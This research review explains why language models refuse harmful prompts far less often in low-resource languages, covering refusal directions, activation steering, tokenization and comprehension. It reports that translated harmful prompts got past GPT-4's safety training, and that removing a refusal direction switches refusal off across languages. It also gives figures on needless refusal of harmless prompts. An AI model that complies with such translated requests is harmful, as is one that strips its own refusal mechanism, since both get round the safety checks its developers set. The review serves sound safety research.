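# Why harmful prompts in low-resource languages fail to trigger refusal in language models

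## The refusal gap and what models share across languages

Developers train chat models to refuse, or decline to carry out, requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon, and to answer ordinary ones. They do most of this training in English and a few other widely written languages. The behaviour carries over to many other languages, but poorly to low-resource ones, which have little text in the models' training data. A model that refuses a harmful request in English or German will often answer the same request in Yoruba, Amharic or Khmer.

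In October 2023, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach) reported that translated harmful prompts succeeded against GPT-4 about 79% of the time when several low-resource languages were combined, compared with under 15% for better-resourced languages and under 1% for the English originals. The same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues) found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies.

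A lack of safety training in low-resource languages is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't fully account for the refusal gap. Refusal appears to depend on an internal representation that many languages share, so a prompt in Yoruba should be able to trigger it in the same way as a prompt in German.

### The size of the gap

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured refusal in three open models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All are small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers gave each model 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages, and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, label every reply as a refusal or not.

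Developers rarely publish how much of each language went into training, so Aziz and colleagues ranked the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% count as high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% as medium, and those below 0.1% as low. The low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. In the table, harmful refusal is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines, and harmless refusal is the share of harmless prompts it declines.

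| Model | Harmful refusal, high-resource | Harmful refusal, medium | Harmful refusal, low | Harmless refusal, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Refusal of harmful prompts falls by 9 percentage points from the high-resource languages to the medium-resource ones, then by another 35 in the low-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues stress that harmless refusal stays low throughout. In the low-resource languages it is 9.8%, which is low next to the 43.9% for harmful prompts but about nine times the rate in the high-resource languages, which is near 1%. Selectivity, which is harmful refusal minus harmless refusal, drops from about 87 percentage points to about 34. Yoruba accounts for a good part of the rise in harmless refusal;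 without it, the low-resource average is 6.5%.

Qwen's selectivity is close to zero in both Amharic and Yoruba, but its refusal rates are very different. In Amharic it refuses almost nothing, declining 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba it refuses often, declining 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. A single cause may not explain both results.

A language's scarcity on the web also does not by itself determine how often a given model refuses harmful prompts. Gemma refuses 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili, while Qwen refuses 22.9% of the same prompts. Llama refuses only 57.0% in Japanese, a high-resource language.

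These figures all count refusals, so they do not distinguish replies that comply with the harmful prompt from deflections, which are off-topic or incoherent answers.

### Activations, directions and scores

To explain the gap, researchers look at what happens between the prompt and the reply. A model first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. It then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for every token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe the process for Llama-2, an earlier Meta model. In its smallest version each vector has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers. Every layer computes an update from the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it, and adds that update to what was there:

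$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + u$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, $u$ is the update, and $h_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that goes on to the next layer. Researchers call $h_{\text{out}}$ the token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities determine whether the reply is likely to open with an apology or an answer. Because each update draws on everything earlier in the text, the activation at the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt, and researchers studying refusal usually examine this activation.

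What they look for is a direction. Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation of each at the same layer, and average within each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference in means:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_H$ is the mean activation of the harmful prompts and $\mu_N$ is the mean activation of the harmless ones. The denominator scales the result to length one, so only its direction matters. The score of a new prompt $x$ is the projection $s(x) = h(x)^\top v$, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products.

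Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the harmful prompts averaged (3, 5) and the harmless ones (0, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 5.8 and the harmless average 0.8. A new prompt with activation (2, 3) scores 3.6, slightly closer to the harmful average. The score depends only on the activation's position along this one line.

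Aziz and colleagues call $v$ the harmfulness direction and $s(x)$ the harmfulness score. Others do much the same subtraction and call the result the refusal direction. It is unclear which name fits better, because in English a model refuses most harmful prompts and hardly any harmless ones. The subtraction may therefore pick up a marker of harm, a marker of the coming refusal, or a blend of the two. *Minionese* (2026) reviews 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that these are distinct signals.

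A score can show that an activation contains information about harm, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs, or remove each activation's component along it, and observe whether refusals appear or disappear. This method, called steering, is a causal test because altering a direction that merely accompanied refusal would make no difference.

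### Two measures of separation

Separation is a general term for how distinct a model's activations on harmful prompts are from its activations on harmless ones. Researchers measure it in different ways that can give conflicting results, and a fair amount of the dispute about low-resource languages comes from their choice of measure.

The silhouette score treats the harmful and harmless prompts as two clusters of points. For one prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the prompts in the other cluster. Its silhouette value is

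$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for the whole set is the average over all prompts. It runs from -1 to 1. A prompt that lies 4 units from its own cluster and 6 from the other gets 0.33. Values near 1 mean tight clusters far apart, and values near zero mean that the clusters run into each other.

AUC (area under the curve) depends only on the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

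Differences in topic, length or phrasing spread the activations out and pull the silhouette score towards zero, even if one direction perfectly separates harmful from harmless prompts. AUC on the harmfulness score is unaffected by this spread. It is also unaffected by the overall level of the scores, which matters a good deal for refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5, and in English harmful prompts score between 6 and 8 and harmless ones between 0 and 2. If the same prompts score 3 units lower in another language, the harmful ones score between 3 and 5 and the model refuses none of them. AUC is still 1, because every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one.

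### A middle region that languages share

Comparing Yoruba and English prompts along one line in activation space makes sense only if the model represents both languages in roughly the same space. There is decent evidence that models share such a space across languages, at least those with plenty of text.

Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2, whose training text was almost 90% English. They wrote prompts with a single correct next word, such as a short list of French words with their Chinese translations that breaks off after "fleur". To see which word each layer would predict, they applied the model's final read-out step to the intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens. Through the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle, although the prompt contained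 no English. The Chinese word became more probable than "flower" only in the last few layers.

Wendler and colleagues argue that the model's middle layers operate in a "concept space" that serves several languages but lies closer to English than to the others, because English dominated the training data. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model translates into English, works in English and translates back.

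Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to ordinary sentences and other models in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They computed the cosine similarity between activations for the two sentences in each of 5,260 professionally translated English and Chinese pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Raw similarities are hard to interpret in thousands of dimensions, so they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched sentences. True translations were more alike than mismatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The pattern held even in BLOOM, a model with a fairly balanced mix of languages.

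The dominant language does not have to be English. In Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, English text passed through a region nearer to Chinese. Wu and colleagues also used the dominant language to alter activations in the shared region, which researchers call the shared semantic space, and the model's output on other kinds of input changed predictably. This is evidence that the overlap affects the model's output and is not just a by-product of training.

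Wendler and colleagues worked mainly with Chinese, German, French and Russian words, and Wu and colleagues used English and Chinese sentence pairs. Chinese made up only 0.13% of Llama-2's two trillion training tokens, but that is still 2.6 billion tokens. Results from a language with that much text do not guarantee that a model represents a Khmer sentence close to its English translation.

### One refusal direction for many languages

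The shared space matters here mainly if refusal happens within it. The evidence on refusal starts with English. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that suppressed refusal of harmful prompts when removed and induced refusal of harmless ones when added.

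Describing refusal as a single direction now looks like a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals based on policy and refusals because a model lacks a capability. The directions differed geometrically, but steering along them had much the same effect, with the same trade-off between more refusal and more needless refusal. The simplification matters little for comparing languages, because a direction can serve as a causal test even if other directions also matter.

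Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended the test beyond English. They used Google Translate to put Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 languages, including Arabic, Korean, Polish, Thai and Yoruba, and named the resulting dataset PolyRefuse. The harmful prompts came from three published safety collections, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Every language has the same prompts, so if the translations are accurate, differences in refusal between languages cannot come from differences in the prompts' content. Aziz and colleagues later added nine languages to reach their 23.

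Wang and colleagues report compliance rates, the share of harmful prompts that the safety classifier WildGuard did not label as refused. WildGuard read the replies in English translation. Without any intervention, compliance in English was 0.4% for Gemma, 1.9% for Llama and 9.6% for Qwen. In Yoruba, it was 56.6%, 82.9% and 74.0%, respectively.

In a causal test, Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from English prompts alone and removed it while models processed the other languages. Compliance rose steeply in every language in which the models had reliably refused, across four model families. Because this result might have reflected the special place of English in these models, they repeated the test with directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts, in one model from each of three families. Removing each direction also raised compliance in the other languages, to near or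 above 90%.

The reverse test gave consistent results. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai lowered compliance, which fell to 0% for most languages in Gemma. Aziz and colleagues got a compatible result with a direction pooled from ten high-resource languages. Removing it reduced refusal of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

Wang and colleagues found geometry consistent with this behaviour. The difference-in-means vectors of different languages have high cosine similarity around the layers where refusal directions are most effective. This means the vector from the harmless cluster to the harmful one points in roughly the same direction in German, Thai and English, even where the clusters are in different places.

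The results for Yoruba are mixed. Removing the English refusal direction from Gemma raised its Yoruba compliance from 57% to 87%, so the refusals Gemma does produce in Yoruba depend on the shared direction. But adding the English direction lowered Yoruba compliance only from 58% to 28%, while compliance in most languages fell to zero. Directions computed from Yoruba prompts also transferred poorly to other languages in Qwen and Llama. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what they call safety-aligned languages, those in which the model already refuses reliably. They attribute the remaining failures to weak separation of harmful from harmless prompts.

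That limit matters more than the word "universal" in the PolyRefuse paper's title suggests. By the Common Crawl cut-offs, Yoruba is the only low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse, and it fits worst of all the languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in the low-resource languages it studies connect only weakly to the geometry of safety in English, whether they are literal translations or adapted to the local culture. The evidence is correlational, and the paper makes no causal claim.

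The two results are compatible. Steering shows that researchers can stop refusal in many languages by disabling a mechanism in the model, and can produce refusal by activating it directly. It does not show that an ordinary prompt in Yoruba or Amharic activates that mechanism on its own.

### From text to refusal

The steps between a prompt and a refusal make a chain:

text → tokens → meaning → harmfulness signal → refusal

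The model splits the text into tokens, and its early and middle layers build a representation of what the tokens mean together. If the request is harmful, the activation moves towards the harmful end of the harmfulness direction, and if it moves far enough, the model refuses. These steps are less distinct in a real model, but the order is useful because each of the four main explanations of the gap places the failure at a different step.

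One explanation is that the failure begins with tokenization, the first step in processing a prompt. Models build their vocabularies from their training text, so words in languages that are rare in that text tend to break into many small pieces. In *LSR*, a safety benchmark for West African languages, Faruna (2026) names tokenization among the causes of the refusal gap. Lemofouet and colleagues report that rich word-formation and under-represented scripts make fragmentation worse.

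The next explanation is poor comprehension, meaning that the model has seen too little of the language to work out what the prompt asks, however the text is tokenized. The weak-separation explanation is that the model understands some of the prompt, but the activation doesn't reach the shared semantic space where safety training taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The last explanation, which Aziz and colleagues defend, is that the activation does represent the prompt as harmful, but this doesn't trigger a refusal.

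These accounts can all be true at once, since an earlier failure can cause a later one. If a word is split into six fragments, the model may represent its meaning poorly. That may make the representations of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, or simply lower the harmfulness score below the threshold for refusal. Evidence of a late failure therefore does not rule out an earlier one. But if harm can be clearly read from an activation, tokenization and comprehension were good enough for the model to register it, although recognizing a dangerous topic takes less understanding than following a request.

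Refusal rates alone cannot show why a model complies with harmful prompts in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues point out that a model gives the same reply whether it fails to detect the harm or detects it without refusing. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing other predictions on which they differ.

| Explanation | Link that fails | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
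| Fragmented tokenization | Text to tokens | Refusal falls as words break into more pieces, even between languages with similar amounts of training text |
| Poor comprehension | Tokens to meaning | The model also does badly on harmless tasks in the language, and many of its non-refusals are deflections |
| Weak separation away from the shared space | Meaning to harmfulness signal | Harmful and harmless activations overlap, AUC is low, and no choice of threshold restores selectivity |
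| Harm represented without refusal | Harmfulness signal to refusal | AUC is high where refusal is low, and a lower threshold or a stronger signal restores refusal, mainly of harmful prompts |

The explanations conflict most over AUC. Weak separation requires a low AUC in the languages where refusal fails, while the last explanation requires a high one. The right explanation could also differ between languages, even within one model. Qwen almost never refuses in Amharic, as would happen if harmfulness scores stayed below the threshold, but its almost indiscriminate refusals in Yoruba look more like overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts.

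## The case for fragmented tokenization

Developers build a model's tokenizer before they train the model, and safety training doesn't change it. If the tokenizer splits text in some language into many small pieces, the model's first layer receives every prompt in that language already fragmented, and the failure to refuse could begin there.

### How byte-pair encoding cuts text

Many current models use a version of byte-pair encoding (BPE). Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In the usual encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and an Amharic character takes three. To build a vocabulary, a program starts with single bytes and finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text. It joins that pair into a new unit and repeats the process until the vocabulary is full. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 entries. To split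 new text, the tokenizer starts from bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

If a tokenizer's merges include *e* + *r*, *a* + *t*, *at* + *er* and *w* + *ater*, in that order, the five bytes of "water" become one token. The Amharic word for water, ውሃ, has only two characters but takes six bytes. If the sample contained hardly any Amharic, no merges cover those bytes and the word stays at six tokens. Swahili *maji* needs fewer tokens because it has only four bytes and pairs like *ma* are also common in English text.

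Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted tokens per word on the same professionally translated sentences in each language:

| Language | Script | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Swahili | Latin | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Yoruba | Latin, with tone marks | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 11.9 | 6.5 | 3.0 |

Llama averages 11.9 tokens per Amharic word, so it probably splits much of the text into single bytes. The tokens-per-word counts for Swahili somewhat overstate the problem, since one Swahili word can carry the meaning of an English clause.

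The Llama column applies directly to the model that Aziz and colleagues tested. The Qwen column should be close, because *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (Chaudhary, 2026) found that the Qwen 3 and Qwen2.5 tokenizers gave the same output in all five languages checked. The Gemma column is only a rough guide, because Gemma 4 is two generations newer than Gemma-2.

A shortage of merges is one cause of fragmentation. Another is an earlier step, in which the tokenizer splits the text into chunks that roughly correspond to words. Merges never cross chunk boundaries. The splitting rule in Llama-3 and Qwen3 accepts only letters inside a word, but Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, classes Nepali vowel signs as marks, so the rule breaks a Nepali word at every vowel sign. In Chaudhary's example, the two words *nepālko sarkār*, "government of Nepal", become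 six chunks, four of which begin with a vowel sign that belongs to the consonant before it.

Adding vocabulary reduces fragmentation only slightly. Llama-3 needs 2.58 times as many tokens for Nepali as for the same text in English. When Chaudhary added 1,000 Nepali merges, the ratio fell to 2.32, and adding another 63,000 lowered it only to 2.20.

Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala also write vowels with such marks, so the same rule splits their words too. It also splits some Yoruba words, because a letter like ọ́ needs a separate accent mark. Amharic has no such marks, and its words are fragmented only because merges are missing. Missing merges can split words just as heavily. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) reports 3.8 tokens per Nepali word for Llama-3 and 3.1 for Gemma-2, but 4.3 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 keeps vowel signs attached to their words, but its training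 text contained little in the Nepali script.

### How fragments could weaken refusal

The token for "water" has a vector that training has shaped around that one word, while the bytes of the Amharic equivalent, ውሃ, have vectors shared by many unrelated characters. The first byte, for instance, is the same for the basic characters of the Ethiopic, Burmese and Khmer scripts. The model has to use some of its early layers to combine these fragments into something that corresponds to a word.

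Developers do most safety training in languages that the tokenizer handles well, so this training could tie refusal to familiar token patterns, or to word meanings that the model has already formed by a certain layer. If the model needs more layers to combine the tokens of an Amharic word into a meaning, the refusal mechanism receives a weak signal at the layers it depends on. The model may still work out the request in later layers and answer it. This hypothesis therefore differs from poor comprehension, because the model might understand the request correctly but too late to trigger refusal.

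Aziz and colleagues' steering results make the timing idea plausible. Removing the harmfulness direction reduced refusal most at layer 10 in Llama, layer 15 in Qwen and layer 20 in Gemma. Llama has 32 layers, so on this account it must combine a dozen fragments into a word, and the words into a request, in less than a third of its layers. Llama also splits Amharic into the smallest pieces of the three models. But the timing idea is a conjecture based on layer numbers, and confirming it would require a study of how words form across the layers.

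There is direct evidence that tokenization can affect refusal. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, found that fragmenting English text without changing its characters weakens the refusal signal in five open models. It is less clear how far this result applies to Amharic. A fragmented English word is unusual input because the model has seen the whole word far more often. Llama, however, normally receives Amharic as fragments, and it learned whatever it learned about the language from them. The English result shows that an unfamiliar segmentation can weaken refusal, but the hypothesis requires the same effect from a segmentation that is long and familiar.

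### The token tax

Researchers have mostly studied how fragmentation affects performance on ordinary tasks. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and five subjects. For each model and subject, they fitted a line relating accuracy in a language to its number of tokens per word. In all 50 cases, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose. The trend was statistically significant in 24 cases, and in 12 after correcting for multiple tests. It was steepest for a large Llama 3.1 model on microeconomics, where each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 18.5 percentage points.

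Lundin and colleagues caution that the cause is hard to isolate, because a language that is rare in the training text gets fewer tokenizer merges and the model also learns less of it. Somide likewise warns that training data confounds the comparison, and found no correlation (r = 0.039) between token counts relative to English and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. Amharic had very high token counts but moderate accuracy, while Wolof had low counts and low accuracy.

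*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful prompts in seven African languages, of which only Amharic uses a non-Latin script. Among the other six, models generally deflected less often in languages with more resources. Amharic has about as many resources as Hausa, but models deflected far more often in Amharic. Akinode and colleagues suspect that its script explains the difference, and they cite the token tax as the likely reason.

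Their per-model results complicate this. On prompts written for an African setting, the nine models they list in detail deflected an average of 37% in Amharic and 17% in Hausa. On direct translations of an existing English set, the averages were 7% and 9%, so Amharic was no longer an exception. The same models refused 82% of the translated prompts in Amharic, 78% in Hausa and only 62% in Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet.

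A model's tokenizer works the same way on both sets of prompts, so if fragmentation alone caused the extra deflections, some of them should also appear on the translations. Fragmentation could still explain the difference if local names and institutions break into even more pieces than ordinary words do. But the models may also know less about these names, or the Amharic versions of these prompts may be harder to follow. The model that labelled the replies also agreed with human annotators least often in Amharic.

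Differences between tokenizers also give the hypothesis little support. By Somide's count, Llama 4 uses 3.7 tokens per Amharic word and GPT-5 uses 9.0. Yet Llama-4-Maverick deflected 34% of the African-setting prompts in Amharic, close to GPT-5.2's 31%. The increase from Hausa to Amharic was smaller for Llama 4 (15 points) than for GPT-5.2 (23 points), as the hypothesis would predict, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

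### Refusal rates by script

If fragmentation drives the refusal gap, models should refuse harmful prompts more often in low-resource languages that use the Latin alphabet than in those whose scripts tokenizers split into many small pieces. Aziz and colleagues did not group their results by script, but their figures for the unmodified models allow the comparison. The table shows how often these models refused harmful prompts, with selectivity in brackets.

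| Language | Script | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Latin | 38.6% (37.8) | 22.9% (13.9) | 86.2% (85.2) |
| Yoruba | Latin | 20.8% (11.0) | 43.5% (3.7) | 66.6% (36.2) |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 9.8% (2.8) | 4.4% (-1.0) | 72.7% (58.3) |
| Burmese | Burmese | 40.2% (32.2) | 29.5% (21.1) | 54.9% (51.1) |
| Khmer | Khmer | 44.8% (39.6) | 31.1% (24.1) | 74.3% (68.9) |
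| Sinhala | Sinhala | 40.9% (36.1) | 41.4% (29.8) | 67.0% (61.2) |

Llama refuses about twice as many harmful prompts in Khmer, Sinhala and Burmese as in Yoruba. Qwen refuses harmless prompts in Yoruba almost as often as harmful ones, so its refusals there are only an apparent exception. In all three models, refusals are less selective in Yoruba than in Burmese, Khmer or Sinhala. Refusals in Swahili are very selective in Gemma, but in Qwen they are less selective than in any of the three Asian languages. The hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite, since Llama and Qwen almost certainly split text in the Asian languages into smaller pieces than text in Swahili or Yoruba.

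The models also refuse most harmful prompts in the seven medium-resource languages (Arabic, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean, Persian and Thai), all of which use non-Latin scripts. A different script therefore doesn't prevent refusal when the model has been trained on enough text in the language.

Amharic is the strongest case for the hypothesis. In Llama and Qwen, selectivity falls from Swahili to Yoruba to Amharic as tokens per word rise. But the drops in selectivity aren't proportional to the increases in tokens per word. Llama loses 27 points of selectivity between Swahili and Yoruba, which differ by only 0.4 tokens per word, and another 8 points between Yoruba and Amharic, which differ by 9. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks, because selectivity had little room left to fall after Yoruba.

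The hypothesis fits less well when models are compared on the same language. Qwen uses little more than half as many tokens as Llama for the same Amharic text, but refuses even fewer of the harmful prompts. In Swahili, the two models have almost identical token counts, but their refusal rates differ by 16 percentage points. Aziz and colleagues also report that harmfulness can still be read from the activations in these languages, which would be surprising if the models never combined the fragments into meaningful units.

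This comparison is not controlled, because the six languages differ in how much text each developer used, how good that text was, and perhaps whether any safety training covered them. If Llama was trained on much more Khmer than Yoruba, the extra text could hide a real effect of fragmentation. Prompt quality may also differ. The Yoruba prompts came from Google Translate, which Akinode and colleagues avoided for Yoruba because it does not reliably preserve tone marks. Missing marks would change both a prompt's meaning and how the tokenizer splits it, so Somide's counts may not fit these prompts exactly. The comparison is therefore evidence against the simple claim that finer fragmentation means less refusal, but fragmentation could still have a smaller effect alongside other factors.

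### Changing only the tokenizer

A clean test would hold the language, the training text, the safety training and the prompts fixed, and change only the tokenizer. If fragmentation causes the failure, the model whose tokenizer produces fewer fragments should refuse harmful prompts more often, but harmless ones at nearly the same rate. Comparing one language in two scripts would be a poorer test, because models usually see far less text in the rarer script. Somide planned such a comparison for Hausa, which people write in both Latin and Arabic letters, but found no suitable parallel text in the Arabic script.

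Chaudhary's experiment comes close to the clean test, although it measured how well models predict text, not whether they refuse. Chaudhary trained copies of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, on the same gigabyte of Nepali and gigabyte of English. One copy of each model kept the original tokenizer. Another got a corrected splitting rule and 32,000 new merges, which cut the number of tokens for Nepali text by 61% in Llama and 77% in Qwen.

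The copies with the original tokenizer still predicted unseen Nepali text better. Chaudhary measured this in bits per byte, where lower is better. Llama scored 0.471 with the original tokenizer and 0.509 with the corrected one, and Qwen scored 0.501 and 0.570. At least on this budget, removing most of the fragmentation did not improve the models' command of the language.

This trial is not a fair test of how the corrected tokenizer would perform in the long run, because its new tokens started as averages of the old fragments' vectors and the models had only a gigabyte of text to improve on them. Training from scratch avoids this handicap, and Chaudhary notes that *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* found a 4.4% improvement in Nepali bits per byte when small models used the corrected rule from the start. Fragmentation therefore probably harms a model's grasp of Nepali somewhat, but the size of that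 harm is weak evidence about refusal, which may depend on a few words in a prompt. Giving matched models like these the same safety training and counting how often each refuses would test the hypothesis directly.

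## The case for poor comprehension

Even if a tokenizer keeps a word whole, the model may not know what the word means. Models learn most of what they know about a language during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they are trained to predict text from a large collection. If that collection contains little Yoruba, the model will understand Yoruba poorly, and it cannot refuse a request it doesn't understand. On this view, the shortage of pretraining text is the root cause of the refusal gap, and safety training alone can't close the gap.

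### Topic, request and intent

A model can understand only part of a prompt. Suppose someone asks how to read a partner's messages without the partner finding out. A model with a weak grasp of the language may recognize only that the prompt is about phones and messages. With a better grasp, it also understands that the user wants to see the messages on someone else's phone. The main evidence that the user intends to spy is the phrase about the partner not finding out, and a model could miss that phrase and still give a useful answer.

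A model can miss a prompt's topic, the specific request, or the harmful intent behind it, and each failure should produce different responses. A model that misses the topic should give an irrelevant or incoherent reply, or treat harmful and harmless prompts alike. A model that recognizes the topic but not the request may say something general about the topic, or refuse any prompt that mentions a dangerous topic. A model must understand the request to give a relevant, harmful answer, so poor comprehension can explain such an answer only if the model missed the intent.

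### The two curses

The best-known version of this view comes from Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. They machine-translated a published set of harmful English prompts and gave the translations to GPT-4. After translating the replies back into English, they used GPT-4 again to sort them into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant replies. They then computed two rates:

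$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{refused}} \qquad \text{following rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{irrelevant}}{\text{all}}$$

Shen and colleagues found a harmful rate of at most 2% and a following rate of at least 98% in nine high-resource languages. In the nine low-resource languages they reported, which include Hausa, Igbo, Maori and Urdu, the harmful rate was 25% to 38% and the following rate 65% to 82%. They call the higher harmful rate the harmfulness curse and the lower following rate the relevance curse.

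The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant replies, so it overstates how often GPT-4 gave harmful answers. In Hausa, the following rate was 76%, so 24 of every 100 replies were irrelevant. The harmful rate of 32% applies to the other 76, which makes about 24 harmful replies and about 52 refusals. Averaged over the nine low-resource languages, 22% of all replies were harmful and 26% were irrelevant. Slightly more than half of the replies that weren't refusals were therefore irrelevant to the prompt.

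Shen and colleagues then tested whether safety training could remove the curses. They started with the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had only been pretrained, and a public dataset of English prompts with preferred and rejected replies. They translated the dataset into four high-resource and five low-resource languages and trained the model on all ten languages together, including English, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good example replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a second model, the reward model, to score replies as people would, and then adjusts the main model to produce replies with high scores. For comparison, they tested Meta's own chat version of Llama-2.

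| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Fine-tuning reduced the harmful rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by 10 in the low-resource ones. RLHF started from the fine-tuned model and undid much of that progress. The reward model's low accuracy helps explain why. It picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, about the same as chance. Training on low-resource data alone did not help, even in the language of the data.

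Shen and colleagues infer that the bottleneck is pretraining. The base model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages, and the gap opened only when they added safety training. The safety data covered all the languages evenly, so an imbalance in that data can't be the cause, which leaves the model's weak grasp of the low-resource languages as the explanation.

The inference is reasonable but not very secure. A base model hardly refuses anything, so its equal rates of harmful responses across languages are little evidence of what it understands. The safety data were balanced in quantity but probably not in quality, because machine translation is worse for low-resource languages. This process of elimination also doesn't rule out fragmented tokenization as a cause.

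Shen and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more directly, with a version of Llama-2 called ALMA that had extra pretraining on multilingual text. After the same fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% without the extra pretraining. But the rate in high-resource languages fell by the same 2.4 points. If a shortage of low-resource text were the cause, the extra pretraining should have lowered the rate more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

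### Whether pretraining is a hard limit

Most of the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed still attribute poor transfer of safety training to uneven pretraining. The review also describes newer methods that improve safety in low-resource languages without new pretraining. Liang and colleagues change a small share of a model's weights, using a formula based on a language in which the model is already safe. Shin and Hwang copy safety-related layers from one model into another that specializes in a low-resource language. Bu and colleagues train a model to represent the same prompt consistently across languages, without example replies in the target languages.

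If pretraining had left these models unable to understand the prompts, such methods could have done little. Their success suggests that pretraining limits how much safety training can achieve but does not prevent it from working. Lemofouet and colleagues are more cautious, noting that researchers have barely tested such methods on African languages. They expect only marginal gains until pretraining covers those languages better.

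Comprehension may also improve after pretraining. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a successor to the Qwen model in Aziz and colleagues' study, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The model scored 68.5% in English, 19.8% in Swahili and 12.8% in Yoruba, which is close to guessing. An adapted version, GlobMed-Qwen3-8B, scored 26.2% in both African languages.

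### Deflected replies

The relevance curse is a reason to count irrelevant replies separately, and TukaBench does this for more recent models. Akinode and colleagues built it from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful English prompts and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these prompts into seven African languages. They also adapted the harmful prompts to African settings and translated 343 new harmful prompts that people in Nigeria had written in English. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as jailbroken (giving the harmful help), refused or deflected.

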